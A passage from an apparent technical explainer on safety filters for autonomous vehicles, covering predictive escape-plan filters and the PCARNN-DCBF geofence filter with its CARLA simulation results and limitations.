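subject to x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), with every x_i on the track, every u_i within the actuator limits, and x_N in a safe set

The controller's desired command is u_d, and the filter passes u₀ to the car. The rest of the sequence is an escape plan that ends in the safe set, a group of states near the centre line from which a simple feedback controller can keep the car on the track indefinitely. If such a plan exists after the desired command, the filter does not change that command. The version used on the cars also penalises abrupt changes of command.

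The guarantee comes from reusing the old plan. If an escape plan exists now, the car can follow its first step. The remaining steps, plus one step of the simple controller, form a valid plan for the next moment, so a plan always exists, provided the car moves exactly as the model predicts. Tearle and colleagues used a single-track model with a simplified Magic Formula, and demonstrated the filter with a human driver and a neural network trained to imitate driving.

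### PCARNN–DCBF: a correction that keeps the safe command easy to compute

A filter that searches over a whole escape plan needs a lot of computing time, and a neural network in the model makes the search harder. *PCARNN–DCBF* (Yu and Scheidegger, 2025) restricts the form of the learned correction so that the filter solves only a very small problem. The filter keeps a car inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map, for example around a test track or harbour.

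The model is a single-track model with Magic Formula tyres and two neural networks, or one network with two outputs:

dx/dt = [f(x) + Δf(x)] + [g(x) + Δg(x)] u

The state x contains forward speed, sideways speed, yaw rate and steering angle. The command u contains the steering rate and the lengthwise force. The physical terms are f and g. The learned correction Δf adjusts the car's motion without a command, and Δg adjusts the effect of a command. Neither correction depends on u, so doubling the command in a given state doubles its effect. Such a model is called control-affine. Including the steering angle in the state makes this form possible, because tyre forces depend nonlinearly on that angle.

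The filter measures safety as the distance h from the car to the boundary, which is positive inside. Every cycle has four steps:

1. The software predicts the car's position 0.3 seconds ahead under the controller's command.
2. It checks whether the predicted h is at least 60 per cent of the present h, and above a fixed minimum. If so, it leaves the command alone. A car 5 m from the boundary must still be at least 3 m away after 0.3 seconds.
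3. If the check fails, it repeats the prediction with slightly different steering rates and with full braking. This shows how much each command changes h.
4. It finds the smallest change to the two commands that satisfies

   h_pred + J₁ Δu₁ + J₂ Δu₂ + ξ ≥ h_required

J₁ and J₂ are the effects from step 3, and Δu₁ and Δu₂ are the changes in steering rate and force. The slack ξ lets the software miss the target, with a large penalty, when the actuators cannot reach it. With a linear constraint and only two commands, a computer can solve this problem quickly and reliably. If a general network replaced the model, the effect of a command could be strongly nonlinear, and J₁ and J₂ would predict it poorly.

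### Results in simulation

Yu and Scheidegger tested the filter in the driving simulator CARLA, with 397 scenarios for an electric Audi e-tron and 258 for a petrol Lincoln MKZ. In 145 and 98 of them, the car would have left the area without intervention. The score below runs from 0 to 1. It combines how accurately the filter recognised the need to intervene with the share of those interventions that kept the car inside. The figures are the best for each type of model:

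| Model in the filter | Audi | Lincoln |
|---|---|---|
| Single-track model | 0.850 | 0.832 |
| Simple model of steering geometry | 0.896 | 0.905 |
| Neural network only | 0.910 | 0.771 |
| Physics with an unrestricted correction | 0.913 | 0.748 |
| PCARNN, one shared network | 0.918 | 0.922 |
| PCARNN, two networks | 0.935 | 0.913 |

The Lincoln results are the most useful because they show that the form of a correction can determine whether it helps. The filter performed worse with an unrestricted correction than with the physical model alone, but better with the restricted one.

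The advantage over physics is small on the Lincoln, where the best learned model scores only 0.017 higher than the simple geometric model, though the geometric model raised a false alarm in about 14 of the 160 safe scenarios and the learned model in 8. The ranking on the Audi is sensitive to the filter's setting γ, the share of the remaining distance that the car may use up in 0.3 seconds. Raising γ from 0.45 to 0.46 lowered the best model's score from 0.935 to 0.901, a bigger drop than its lead over the unrestricted correction.

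The short preview is a more serious limitation. When the filter could only brake, the shared-network version scored 0.634 on the Lincoln and 0.595 on the Audi. A check that simulates a full emergency stop, up to 5 seconds ahead, scored 0.806 and 0.802 with the same learned model. Braking distance probably explains much of the gap. A car driving straight at the boundary at 15 m/s covers 4.5 m in 0.3 seconds, so the 60 per cent rule triggers at about 11 m, but stopping at 8 m/s² takes 14 m. Yu and Scheidegger acknowledge that the preview length and the target are engineering choices, and that they have no proof that a safe command will always exist.

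Their fallback would also almost never trigger. The software commands full braking if the small problem has no solution, but the slack ξ ensures that the problem practically always has one. To work, the fallback would have to trigger when ξ, which the software already logs, becomes large.

The restriction on the correction also makes the model least accurate in an emergency, when the car brakes hard in a bend. Braking reduces the available cornering grip following a curve called the friction circle, but at any given state the model can only reduce cornering force in proportion to braking force. All the tests took place in simulation, but Yu and Scheidegger plan to test a real car on slippery winter roads, which would expose this weakness.

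### When the filter makes the same mistake

A filter that predicts with the corrected model inherits its errors. In the bend with the leaves, a predictive filter that assumes a friction coefficient of 0.8 would find an escape plan at 14 m/s and let the car enter. Even inside the bend, a 0.3-second preview would barely reveal the problem, because the missing 1.1 m/s² changes the car's position by only 5 cm in that time.

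One reply is to have the filter keep the planned path further from the edge, by the largest distance that the model error could cause. Tearle and colleagues point to earlier extensions of their method for uncertain models. The difficulty is that the extra distance can be large. A car 1.8 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side, and an uncorrected lateral acceleration error of 0.5 m/s² would carry it that far in 1.8 seconds. Steering against the error as it appears reduces the distance needed, but only while the tyres have grip left.

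Another reply is to give the filter an independent model. PCARNN returns to pure physics if the software sets both learned terms to zero, so a second copy without the corrections could check each command. The EU regulation lists diverse systems for the same function as one possible safety measure. The second copy would catch a correction that has learned something absurd, but not an error that both models share, and both may take their speed from the same sensors and assume the same friction. For the leaves, the second model would need its own, lower friction value.
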